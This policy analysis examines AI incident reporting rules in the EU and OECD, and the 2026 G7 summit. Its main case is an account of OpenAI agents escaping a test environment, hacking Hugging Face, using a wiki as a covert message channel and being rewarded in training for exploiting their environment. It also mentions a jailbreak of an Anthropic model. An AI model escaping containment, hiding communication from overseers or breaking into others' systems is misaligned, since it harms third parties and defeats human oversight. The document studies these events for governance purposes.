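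Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that an Anthropic model had gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. Two more OpenAI cases, both from the spring, became public in September. In one, agents had used a dormant German-language wiki to exchange messages for two months, leaving about 18,000 posts. In the other, agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry.

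### What a company has to report, and how fast

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to severe harm, such as a death or the irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of the terms in this definition vague or undefined. A provider of a model with systemic risk must report such incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", which the Act doesn't define in days.

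The EU Code of Practice (Future of Life Institute edition) sets specific reporting deadlines. It also lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate item, which the Act's definition does not. The last column of the table applies the deadlines to a company that, like OpenAI, learned on 20 July that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | First report due within | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
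| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 22 July |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 25 July |
| Death | 10 days | 30 July |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | 4 August |

The first report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, and any steps the company has taken or recommends to the authorities. While the case remains open, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the case being resolved and must also include a root cause analysis. A case counts as resolved only once the company has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the systemic risk behind it.

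The Commission published a template for serious incident reports in November 2025. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without that assurance, a company's lawyers would advise it to wait before filing.

### The July case against the deadlines

The main dates come from OpenAI's account, except for the June alert. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* describes that alert, drawing on OpenAI's technical report.

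- **Late May:** an OpenAI team notices that agents in testing are reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff on duty decide that the evaluation doesn't need to stop.
- **11 July:** agents get into Hugging Face's servers.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is responsible.
- **19 July:** OpenAI's security monitoring detects unusual activity.
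- **20 July:** OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI says publicly that its models were involved.
- **2 August:** the Commission's enforcement powers take effect.
- **26 August:** OpenAI publishes its technical report.

The break-in was a cyberattack, so the five-day deadline most clearly applies, which gave OpenAI until 25 July. OpenAI seems to have told the AI Office in time. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an online article with no named publisher, quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of their incidents before these became public. That source is weak, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* also reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face case. Neither article gives the date of the formal report, so outsiders can't tell whether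 OpenAI filed it by 25 July or only called.

The deadlines would not have helped Hugging Face. They run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, and OpenAI became aware of this nine days after its agents got into Hugging Face's systems. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police.

The best time to step in was between late May and the end of June, when OpenAI had two warnings and nobody outside the company had yet been harmed on the scale of July. The Code did not require a report at that stage. A near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't, appears only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident that did happen. The AI Office can therefore learn about earlier warnings from the final report, when it is too late to use them to prevent the incident.

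Developers run enormous numbers of tests and models misbehave in many of them, so requiring a report on every near miss could produce thousands of reports, more than the AI Office's small staff could read. A narrower rule could require a company to report whenever a model under test reaches outside systems without permission, even if it does no damage there. That rule would have covered the discovery in late May.

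### The wiki and RubyGems

The two spring cases are harder to match to a deadline. Nobody has shown measurable harm from the wiki posts, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the Code sets no clear deadline for a model that misbehaves without doing damage.

News organisations disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki case. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote on 7 September that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had confirmed an incident report on it. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported it. The Brussels Times, citing the Belga news agency, wrote in *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) that Regnier, when asked about the wiki, said the Commission had received "an incident report from OpenAI". That could also have meant the report on Hugging Face, which may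 explain the disagreement. Reuters' more specific version is probably right, but the AI Office could resolve this by publishing a list of the reports it receives, with only the company's name, the date and a one-line subject for each.

There is less doubt about the RubyGems case. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report, though the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company. OpenAI says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm outside researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit. If OpenAI is right, it probably wasn't required to report anything. But OpenAI itself makes the first decision about whether it must report an incident, and Euractiv infers that it interprets "serious incident" rather narrowly.

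Regnier would not say when the wiki report arrived. According to The Next Web, Reuters had found that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed the case on 5 September. Without the filing date, nobody outside the Commission can judge whether the delay was "undue".

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

The larger legal question is whether OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face case. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this rule applies to a model that escapes a contained test and affects real systems.

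Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about whether the case fell under the reporting duty. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, Küsters considers it the most consequential AI security incident so far but thinks the exemption probably puts it outside the duty. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), concludes that the case was reportable but that future ones may not be.

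The main argument against a duty is that the model chiefly responsible was a prototype. OpenAI (2026) stressed in an update to its first disclosure that it had never intended to release this model and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Legislators included the exemption so researchers could experiment without asking a regulator first, and OpenAI believed it was running an isolated experiment. Nobody had chosen to test the model in the real world, so it would be odd to call this real-world testing.

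The argument for a duty rests mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, points out that this model has been released in Europe and that OpenAI has to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI says Sol agents repeated part of the attack and copied some private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with weaker safeguards than the one it sells, but under the Code's definitions, a version of a leading model with few or no safeguards still counts as that model.

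Herbosch and Bastians seem to have the stronger argument. Sol's part was small, but the Act requires only that the system led to the harm "directly or indirectly", and a company can't avoid the duty just because an unreleased model did more of the damage. Still, if the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a good argument that it owed the AI Office nothing under the Act, even though Hugging Face would have suffered almost the same break-in.

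The Code is broader, because signatories commit to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. But as with the Code's other commitments on unreleased models, it is doubtful whether the Commission could enforce this one where the Act does not apply. No court has had to decide the question, since OpenAI reported the Hugging Face case. Legislators have a strong reason to settle it before a court does, because the exemption favours developers that keep their most dangerous models for internal use.

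### What the Commission did next

Regnier warned of possible recalls on 11 September, the same day researchers published their findings on RubyGems. Cornelißen reported that, when asked whether the Act gave the Commission any means to act, Regnier replied, "It's not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He did not say whether the Act applied to the unreleased model.

In October the Commission moved from warnings to a formal inquiry. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the 14th that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's summary, both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The law's clearest benefit here is probably that the AI Office can demand more information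 and fine a company for a misleading answer, while a reader who finds a company's public account insufficient can only complain.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, had told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the AI Office's first requests covered security, including whether companies run their models in environments they can't break out of. In November the Commission went back to both companies with further questions, which Uuk summarises from a report by the news site Rapporteur. It wanted to know:

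- how many incidents there had been
- where the EU was affected
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest

If the duty to report had worked as intended, the AI Office would already have had a count of at least the serious cases when it asked the first question in November. That it still asked suggests that it doubted the companies had told it about everything, or that it wanted to hear about cases they had not considered serious. The second question may be about jurisdiction as well as harm, since the Commission's case is stronger if it can show damage in Europe.

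Beyond these incidents, developers rely increasingly on automated tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Küsters argues that these tools offer little practical protection, because it is much easier to notice bad behaviour in one record than to raise a useful alarm across millions. The events of June support him only in part, because a tool did raise an alarm and people decided not to stop the test. If models' reasoning becomes harder to read, companies will also find it harder to reconstruct what happened, and their root-cause reports to the AI Office will be less useful.

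### The OECD's definitions and its common framework

The OECD's tools for incidents are separate from the questionnaire that companies fill in. Under its 2024 definitions, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The kinds of harm are similar to those in the AI Act: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

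These definitions fit the cases of 2026 better than the EU's because they expressly include development, whether or not a model is on the market, and have a separate category for near misses. The agents' access to the internet, discovered in late May, would have been a hazard, and the break-in at Hugging Face was an incident. But companies don't have to report either to the OECD.

In February 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework for incidents, a template that governments and others can adopt so that their records are comparable. Most of its 29 criteria are optional, including much of the technical information about the system. The mandatory ones cover basic facts about the event and the harm. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, the framework can support both mandatory and voluntary reporting. A government could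 therefore use it as the starting point for an incident law. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 only China and the EU had made reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI.

### A monitor that reads the news

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the public part of this work. It collects news articles, and software summarizes each event and labels it an incident or a hazard. Its first entry on the case, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), has the same July date as OpenAI's disclosure.

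The entries are less reliable than readers might expect from the OECD. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) stated that the models had breached Hugging Face "and four other platforms". But OpenAI's update of the same day reported access to four individual accounts on four services, with no sign of a wider breach of those services. The entry also lists the AI system as ChatGPT, although the models involved were a research prototype and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol under evaluation.

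At least two more entries followed in August, one on OpenAI's pause in development and one on a US state's investigation. Anyone who counted entries to measure how often agents escape would count the same break-in several times. The OECD reasonably warns on each page that the content doesn't represent its official views, but that warning doesn't give governments a total they can trust.

A monitor built on news also can't record an incident before journalists cover it, and it misses any incident that a company keeps quiet. The wiki case began in the spring, but outside researchers didn't expose it until around the start of September.

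### What the 2026 company reports had to include

In version 2.0 of its reporting framework, the OECD asks organisations how they use incident reports to find risks, how they share information about incidents, and whether outsiders can report incidents to them. These questions are all about procedures, so a developer can answer every one without mentioning that an incident has taken place.

OpenAI and Anthropic both filed new reports between June and September 2026, so at least one of them may have been writing its answers while investigating its agents. Neither had to mention the incidents, and if either did, its report has played no visible part in what people know about them. The published accounts by journalists, lawyers and METR rely on the companies' own statements or on separate investigations, and none mentions an OECD report.

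A stronger complaint than silence is that a developer's answer can be true and still leave a serious gap between what it says and what the developer does. A developer's description of "continuous monitoring" of its agents in the summer of 2026 would have been true even if its staff had dismissed an alert in June, because the monitoring existed and raised the alert. The incidents therefore showed how little such answers commit a company to, more than they tested the answers' accuracy.

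### Where the public's information came from

| Source | First information on the July case | What the public learned from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 16 July | An autonomous agent had broken in; its owner was unknown |
| OpenAI | 21 July | Which models were involved and, in August, which warnings the company had missed |
| OECD monitor | 21 July | Summaries of news reports |
| AI Office | 31 July | That the companies had informed it, but not what they had said |
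| METR | 26 August | How many agents took part, and how they behaved |
| Company reports to the OECD | 2 October, the date on the OECD's list | Answers to questions about procedures |

OpenAI's disclosures improved over time. In July it described its test environment as "highly isolated" and wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. In August it admitted that a team had seen agents reach the internet in May, and that some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which is a more damaging admission than anything in the OECD reports of 2025. Even so, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed some things.

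METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, added the number of agents involved, the kind of detail a company is least likely to volunteer. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face. Until then people had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

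This was better evidence than a company's own account, but it depended on the company's permission, whereas an investigator with legal powers could have chosen which dates to examine. METR states that the report notes every OpenAI redaction that was important to its conclusions. The period covered ran from 26 June to 13 July, according to the edition that Redwood Research published. It left out the first warnings in May and the days up to 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

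Before METR published this report, it had already asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wants to go further and require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Outsiders could use those records to check a company's account, though someone would first have to remove anything that could help an attacker.

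Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and outside researchers exposed the other two OpenAI cases. In mid-September, OpenAI published further cases of misbehaving models on its own initiative, along with an internal framework for reporting them faster. But by then journalists and regulators had been pressing the company for two months.

Timothy Laseter warns in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reporting and leave governments less informed. That risk is real if every report leads to a fine. But the delay over the wiki suggests that companies also hold back when no rule clearly applies, and LawAI, a legal research institute, cites this reluctance as a main reason to make reporting compulsory.

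### Whether a yearly report could do this job

Yearly public reports are too infrequent to warn anyone about an incident. If a developer had filed with the OECD on 30 June 2026, its next report would have been due a year later, more than eleven months after the break-in. The OECD may request an extra submission before then, but it would first have to hear about the incident from someone else.

Defenders of the framework can say that nobody designed it for incidents like these. The Hiroshima code treats incidents and public reports as separate actions, and some of the incident information that developers are meant to share under it is too sensitive to publish. OpenAI's agents had used flaws in other companies' software, and publishing those flaws before the companies had fixed them would have put more people at risk. The OECD also built its incident framework and monitor separately from the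 company reports. Most organisations that file reports, such as a transport operator or a school, will never have an incident of this kind.

This is convincing as a defence of the timetable but less so as a reason to leave incidents out, because a yearly report is a good place for facts that are no longer urgent. Investors expect a listed company's annual accounts to include the past year's losses. A developer could likewise state how many serious incidents it had in the past twelve months, link to its fuller reports on them, and say what it changed afterwards. None of this would reveal a security flaw that someone could still exploit.

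In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for two of these facts: the number of incidents and the changes the companies had made. Its staff can check the answers but must not disclose confidential material. If the OECD asked model developers the same two questions, nobody would verify the answers, but Hugging Face and the owners of the wiki could at least read them and object.

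## The Evian summit of June 2026: shared norms and unequal access

The G7 governments met twice in France in the weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Their digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after the OECD launched version 2.0 of its reporting framework. The leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June. Three days before the leaders arrived, the United States barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models.

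### What the ministers agreed in Paris

The G7 ministers wrote that they "commend" the revised reporting framework and "recognize it as a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing different approaches to AI risk closer together. They also praised efforts to spread the framework and bring in more participants. This praise commits nobody to anything. The ministers neither called on developers to file reports nor set a date by which they wanted more.

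They did not mention the AI Act either, although the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers would take effect about nine weeks later. That omission is unsurprising in a text that the United States had to approve. It is odder that they acknowledged the Hiroshima process and the form that companies fill in, but never named the Hiroshima code, whose eleven actions are the basis for the form.

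Their one new promise on risk assessment was to start discussions during the French presidency. The discussions would include the OECD and members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies that work on testing AI. The aim was to improve "mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks", along with innovation and adoption.

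Developers' risk ratings are hard to compare. Suppose one developer rates its new model "medium" for biological risk and another rates its own at level two of four. Each company wrote its own scale, so a health ministry can't tell which model would help an attacker more. If the talks produced even a rough conversion between the main scales, the ministry could learn more from the reports companies already publish.

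There is little public sign that the talks have taken place in this form. The digital ministers met again online on 20 October to discuss AI security and the protection of young people, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The meeting led to a chair's statement on AI security, with a high-level expert group as one option. This overlaps with comparing risk assessments but is not the same. France holds the presidency until the end of December, so the ministers still have a few weeks to keep their promise.

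### From safety to adoption and security

The ministers' vocabulary had changed well before Paris. In December 2023, the G7 digital ministers wanted to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy AI worldwide" (G7, 2023). They repeated the three adjectives throughout their Trento declaration of March 2024, which also mentioned the need for "appropriate guardrails". They still used the adjectives that October in Cernobbio (G7, 2024).

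By June 2025 the G7 had dropped "safe" from its list of adjectives for AI. At Kananaskis, the G7 (2025) leaders wrote that they must "better drive innovation and adoption of secure, responsible, and trustworthy AI", and named national security as one of its purposes. The G7 (2025) ministers used the same adjectives in Montréal in December 2025, under the heading "Artificial Intelligence for Growth". The Paris declaration uses "safe" and "safety" only in connection with children online.

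What ministers wanted from company reporting changed too.

| Ministers' text | What they wanted from reporting |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Monitoring tools to help developers "stay accountable", and a public list of organisations that commit to the code |
| March 2024 | Monitoring that would show the code's "impact and effectiveness" |
| October 2024 | Progress on the questionnaire by the end of the year, and a brand for organisations that take part |
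| December 2025 | Continued uptake, and OECD guidance to help people understand the reports |
| May 2026 | More participants, and more coherence between approaches to risk |

In 2024 the ministers wanted to find out whether the code worked, but in 2026 they wanted more organisations to join. The OECD's version 2.0, which uses tick boxes and has many small French filers, fits the later aim much better than the earlier one.

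The change of government in Washington in January 2025 is the obvious explanation for this shift, but it may not be the only one, since Canada also chose prosperity as its theme for 2025. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes how the new administration quickly rebuked the EU for putting safety ahead of innovation. The ministers still worried about risk. In Paris, they made secure AI their first priority and warned that attackers could misuse models for hacking or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. They worried much less about what a model might do by itself, though six weeks later OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's servers.

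### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that use it to defend against cyberattacks, through its Project Glasswing programme.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed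 the letter came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's safeguards and make it find flaws in software. In one case, Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. The company had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and outsiders could not check it without the Amazon report.

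Foreign governments also had reason to wonder about Washington's motive. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, recalls that the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But that dispute can't be the whole explanation, because Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, as DW reported.

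Access came back in stages, and American organisations came first:

- **26 June:** the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies by Bove's count.
- **30 June:** the Commerce Department lifted the export controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide, 19 days after the order.

Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos because Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to widen access. The EU's cybersecurity agency had access by September.

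### Lunch with the developers

The leaders of the G7 and several guest countries had lunch with more than a dozen AI executives on 17 June, while the order was still in force. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Meta's head of AI and the chiefs of smaller developers such as Mistral AI, Cohere and Japan's Sakana AI were also there.

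Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, notes that before Evian, G7 leaders had held a formal summit session with private companies only once, with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Every G7 country had at least one AI company at the Evian session. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Kirton's colleague at the G7 Research Group, Bitter (2026), takes this as a sign that none of the other members wants to depend on the United States.

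Altman asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing" and provide impartial analysis of what models can do. A single standard would benefit a company that sells in every G7 country, but the request also went further than anything the ministers had written in May. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, said afterwards that participants had discussed several proposals, and told the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something."

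The lunch also gave leaders a rare chance to raise the reporting framework with people who could decide to use it, such as the guests from Meta and Mistral AI, neither of which had yet filed a report. There is no public record that any leader raised it.

### One paragraph on frontier AI

The G7 leaders' pledge to coordinate more closely on advanced AI is a single paragraph in their statement on economic growth. In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic* (Macron, 2026), the French president lists nine texts that the leaders adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to critical minerals, and none is about AI. Two news reports that seem to conflict are therefore both right. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, describes a joint statement containing the pledge, while dpa's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access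 and safeguards* (2026) reports that the leaders did not agree on a joint declaration.

In that paragraph, the G7 leaders made three requests "in light of the rapid advancement of capabilities" of frontier models:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should discuss AI's opportunities and risks further, together with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. They should consider the effects on productivity and jobs.
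- The G7's cyber expert group should share more information and identify good practice, "as appropriate".
- Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

All three are addressed to governments and public officials. The leaders asked nothing of the developers they had just met, and they did not mention the Hiroshima process, company reports or access to models. Choosing finance ministers makes some sense, since a model that finds software flaws quickly is a danger to banks. But finance ministries have no part in the reporting framework, and the leaders' request did not connect them to it.

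In a passage on energy in the same statement, the leaders called on all countries to "avoid arbitrary export restrictions". Nobody seems to have applied this to software, though the United States had used export controls against users in every other G7 country five days earlier.

Bitter credits the summit with more, writing that the leaders agreed on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models. That phrase is not in the growth statement. It probably comes from the leaders' text on protecting minors online, which also covers chatbots, so it would be a mistake to read it as an agreement to test frontier models together.

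### The "trusted partners" scheme

The more important negotiation took place outside the official texts. The leaders discussed a scheme to give a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models and exempt them from the ban, according to three diplomatic sources cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies, according to a version of the report carried by GMA Network, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, took part in talks on the sidelines of the opening dinner. Allies would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China.

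Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) calls the scheme a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. It would also have made access something Washington grants to named recipients. Before 12 June, a German software firm could buy access to Fable 5 with a credit card. Under the scheme, someone would first have had to decide that the firm or Germany could be trusted.

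The G7 published no text of the scheme, and the end of the ban two weeks later made it much less urgent. The phrase "trusted partners" then appeared in an American policy. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing their most advanced models. The government was expected to get access up to 30 days before a release. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would see the framework's details. It was unclear who the trusted partners with early access would be, or whether any foreign government would qualify.

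Macron described a broader plan in which several democracies would build a platform for cooperation over the following months, agree common standards and share what they learned about cybersecurity threats. He said ministers would meet in September to finish the work. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to his G7 counterparts on 22 September about setting up an international safety organisation, according to Karadeglija's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). A joint declaration on AI safety and security followed in November (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026).

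### What each government wanted

**The United States** wanted to decide who could use its companies' models. A White House official said the administration had "an open line of communication with our allies". When access returned, Lutnick said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Axios noted in July that his department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. Trump told Axios the problem was that "we are leading everybody by a lot".

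The EU wanted access without giving up its rules. Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch that it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides for Europeans to use the best models safely, according to The National (2026). She noted that the two sides' financial systems are connected, and praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly. On 1 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission hoped to gain access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and already had access to an OpenAI model for cybersecurity. He added that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". The Commission's power to fine the companies it was asking for access would begin a month later.

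**France** was the most critical. *Trump and G7 leaders discuss future of AI* (Arab News, 2026) reports that Macron welcomed American officials' recognition of the dangers of frontier models but described their reaction as "in some regards strictly nationalist". He warned that American developers could lose value if their government switched off access at will, called for international regulation, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. In his closing remarks, Macron traced the G7's work on AI to the Global Partnership on AI and said "we must now go further". He did not mention the reporting framework, which France had helped to relaunch less than three weeks earlier.

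**Germany** took a softer line. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Europe had to engage with Washington so that all countries could benefit from the technology.

**Canada**'s clearest public statements at Evian came from a company rather than its government. Gomez argued that democracies should produce both the best and the second-best AI, so that China would not hold second place. In September it became clear that the government wanted a new organisation, a goal that went well beyond the adoption agenda Canada had promoted as G7 president in 2025.

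**The United Kingdom** had more inside knowledge than most countries because its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release. The Associated Press and dpa reports from the summit give no British position on access, and the government did not respond when Axios asked in August whether it might become a trusted partner.

**Italy** and **Japan** were also quiet on the subject, at least in those reports. Giorgia Meloni told journalists that Ukraine and the Middle East had dominated the talks, but Bitter lists Italy among the members trying to reduce their dependence on American technology. Japan's priorities are easier to see in the ministers' declaration, which welcomes the growth of the Friends Group and its action plan. Japan had spent three years building support for a shared code, an effort that an open quarrel over access would not have helped.

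### What a report is worth in a negotiation

Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) says the order confirmed European fears about an American "kill switch". A bank in Milan that started checking its software with Fable 5 on 10 June would have lost access two days later, with no way to foresee this. Even a perfect OECD report from Anthropic would not have helped it predict what the Commerce Department would do.

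Governments that depend on foreign models need both information about them and access to them, and having the information does not guarantee access. Anthropic had signed the EU Code of Practice, so it should have given the AI Office a report on Fable 5 before releasing it. If it did, the Commission probably knew more about the model than any foreign government except perhaps the British. Europeans and Britons still lost access when everyone else did.

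Public reports give an ally even less leverage in a negotiation. Once OpenAI or Anthropic has published one, every government can read it, including those that did nothing to support the framework. An ally can't trade the report to Washington, which already has it, or threaten to withhold it, because it belongs to an American company.

What Anthropic offered the US government after the ban gives an idea of how much more a government can get when it has real power over a developer. The company promised:

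- expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with staff to help government testers
- quick warnings about serious ways around the safeguards, and threat reports before their publication
- dedicated research teams and a significant amount of computing power for joint work
- help in writing a common security standard for the industry.

It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often. All this took about two and a half weeks. The OECD still does not ask for a test result on its form.

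Some of these benefits may reach other countries. The new filter protects users everywhere, and Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared scale for judging how serious a bypass is. They propose to score how much capability an attacker gains, how many tasks it applies to, how easily the attacker can use the technique, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic hopes this work will start a template for global coordination. If it does, the other G7 governments will be commenting on a first draft written by American companies and officials.

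The allies have some bargaining power. Europe is a large market, as Macron reminded Washington, and it matters to American plans for chips and minerals. In late June, while the ban was still in force, the EU and several European governments signed up to Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supply chains for both. Axios mentions no promise of access in return. According to A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, governments' attitude is that they will build around what they can't get from the United States.

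It is doubtful that any of this pressure ended the ban. Anthropic attributes the outcome to its work with the US government on the evidence and the new filter, and does not mention the summit. Macron and von der Leyen may have made the controls politically harder to keep, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### Whether a light touch keeps Washington involved

Supporters of the G7's approach can argue that a vague text with American support is worth more than a strict one without it. Kirton makes the best case for keeping the United States involved. He argues that the country can't protect its networks or stay ahead of China without help from trusted partners, and that American companies don't want to deal with many different national rules. He also finds that the United States keeps its promises. By his count, it has complied with 76% of the AI and quantum commitments from the 2018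 and 2025 summits, compared with an average of 74% for all members.

These figures offer only limited reassurance. American compliance with the broader set of digital commitments made at Kananaskis was 84%, according to Kirton, below the average of 91%. More importantly, a government that already wants adoption can easily keep a promise to promote it. Kirton was also writing the day before the lunch, and he describes the ban as an executive order, when it was a letter from the Commerce Department. This matters to allies because a department can send another letter at any time.

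The declarations themselves are better evidence for the light touch. The Trump administration has attacked European AI rules since early 2025, yet it approved texts in Montréal and Paris that support the reporting framework. It is unlikely to have done so if the ministers had called for duties and deadlines, or praised the AI Act. Without American approval, some American developers might have hesitated to file reports.

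But this last effect is probably small. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed the EU Code of Practice, which is much more demanding and which the US government dislikes. They have European customers and regulators to consider, whatever their own government says.

The events of June also suggest that the United States objects mainly to other governments' control over American companies, not to strict control of AI as such. Washington took a commercial model away from its users three days after the release because of one technique that Anthropic considered minor. At that point, the Commission could not even fine a company for ignoring it. If that is the main objection, the G7 could have helped the allies without placing a duty on any company, for example by asking for a few days' notice before a government cuts off a model that other members use, or for a confidential explanation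 to their cybersecurity agencies afterwards.

The soft text kept the United States in the process but did not stop it from acting alone two weeks later. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda. If the French presidency ends without the promised talks on comparing risk assessments, the United States will decide whether they happen.

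## Three proposals for what comes next: a Canadian board, an EU pact and a US accord

After Evian, the G7 still had no common way to test frontier models. In autumn 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, Canada, the European Commission and the White House each proposed a different remedy. Canada wants an international board to evaluate models before release, and the Commission wants a global agreement. The White House has persuaded six American companies to hire auditors. Only the American plan has a signed text and dates, and it involves no other country.

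### Canada's Technology Stability Board

In mid-September, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it would make sense to have a global "technology stability" body like the Financial Stability Board. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September and raised the proposal for a board with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. According to Karadeglija, Solomon said the board would evaluate models before developers release them.

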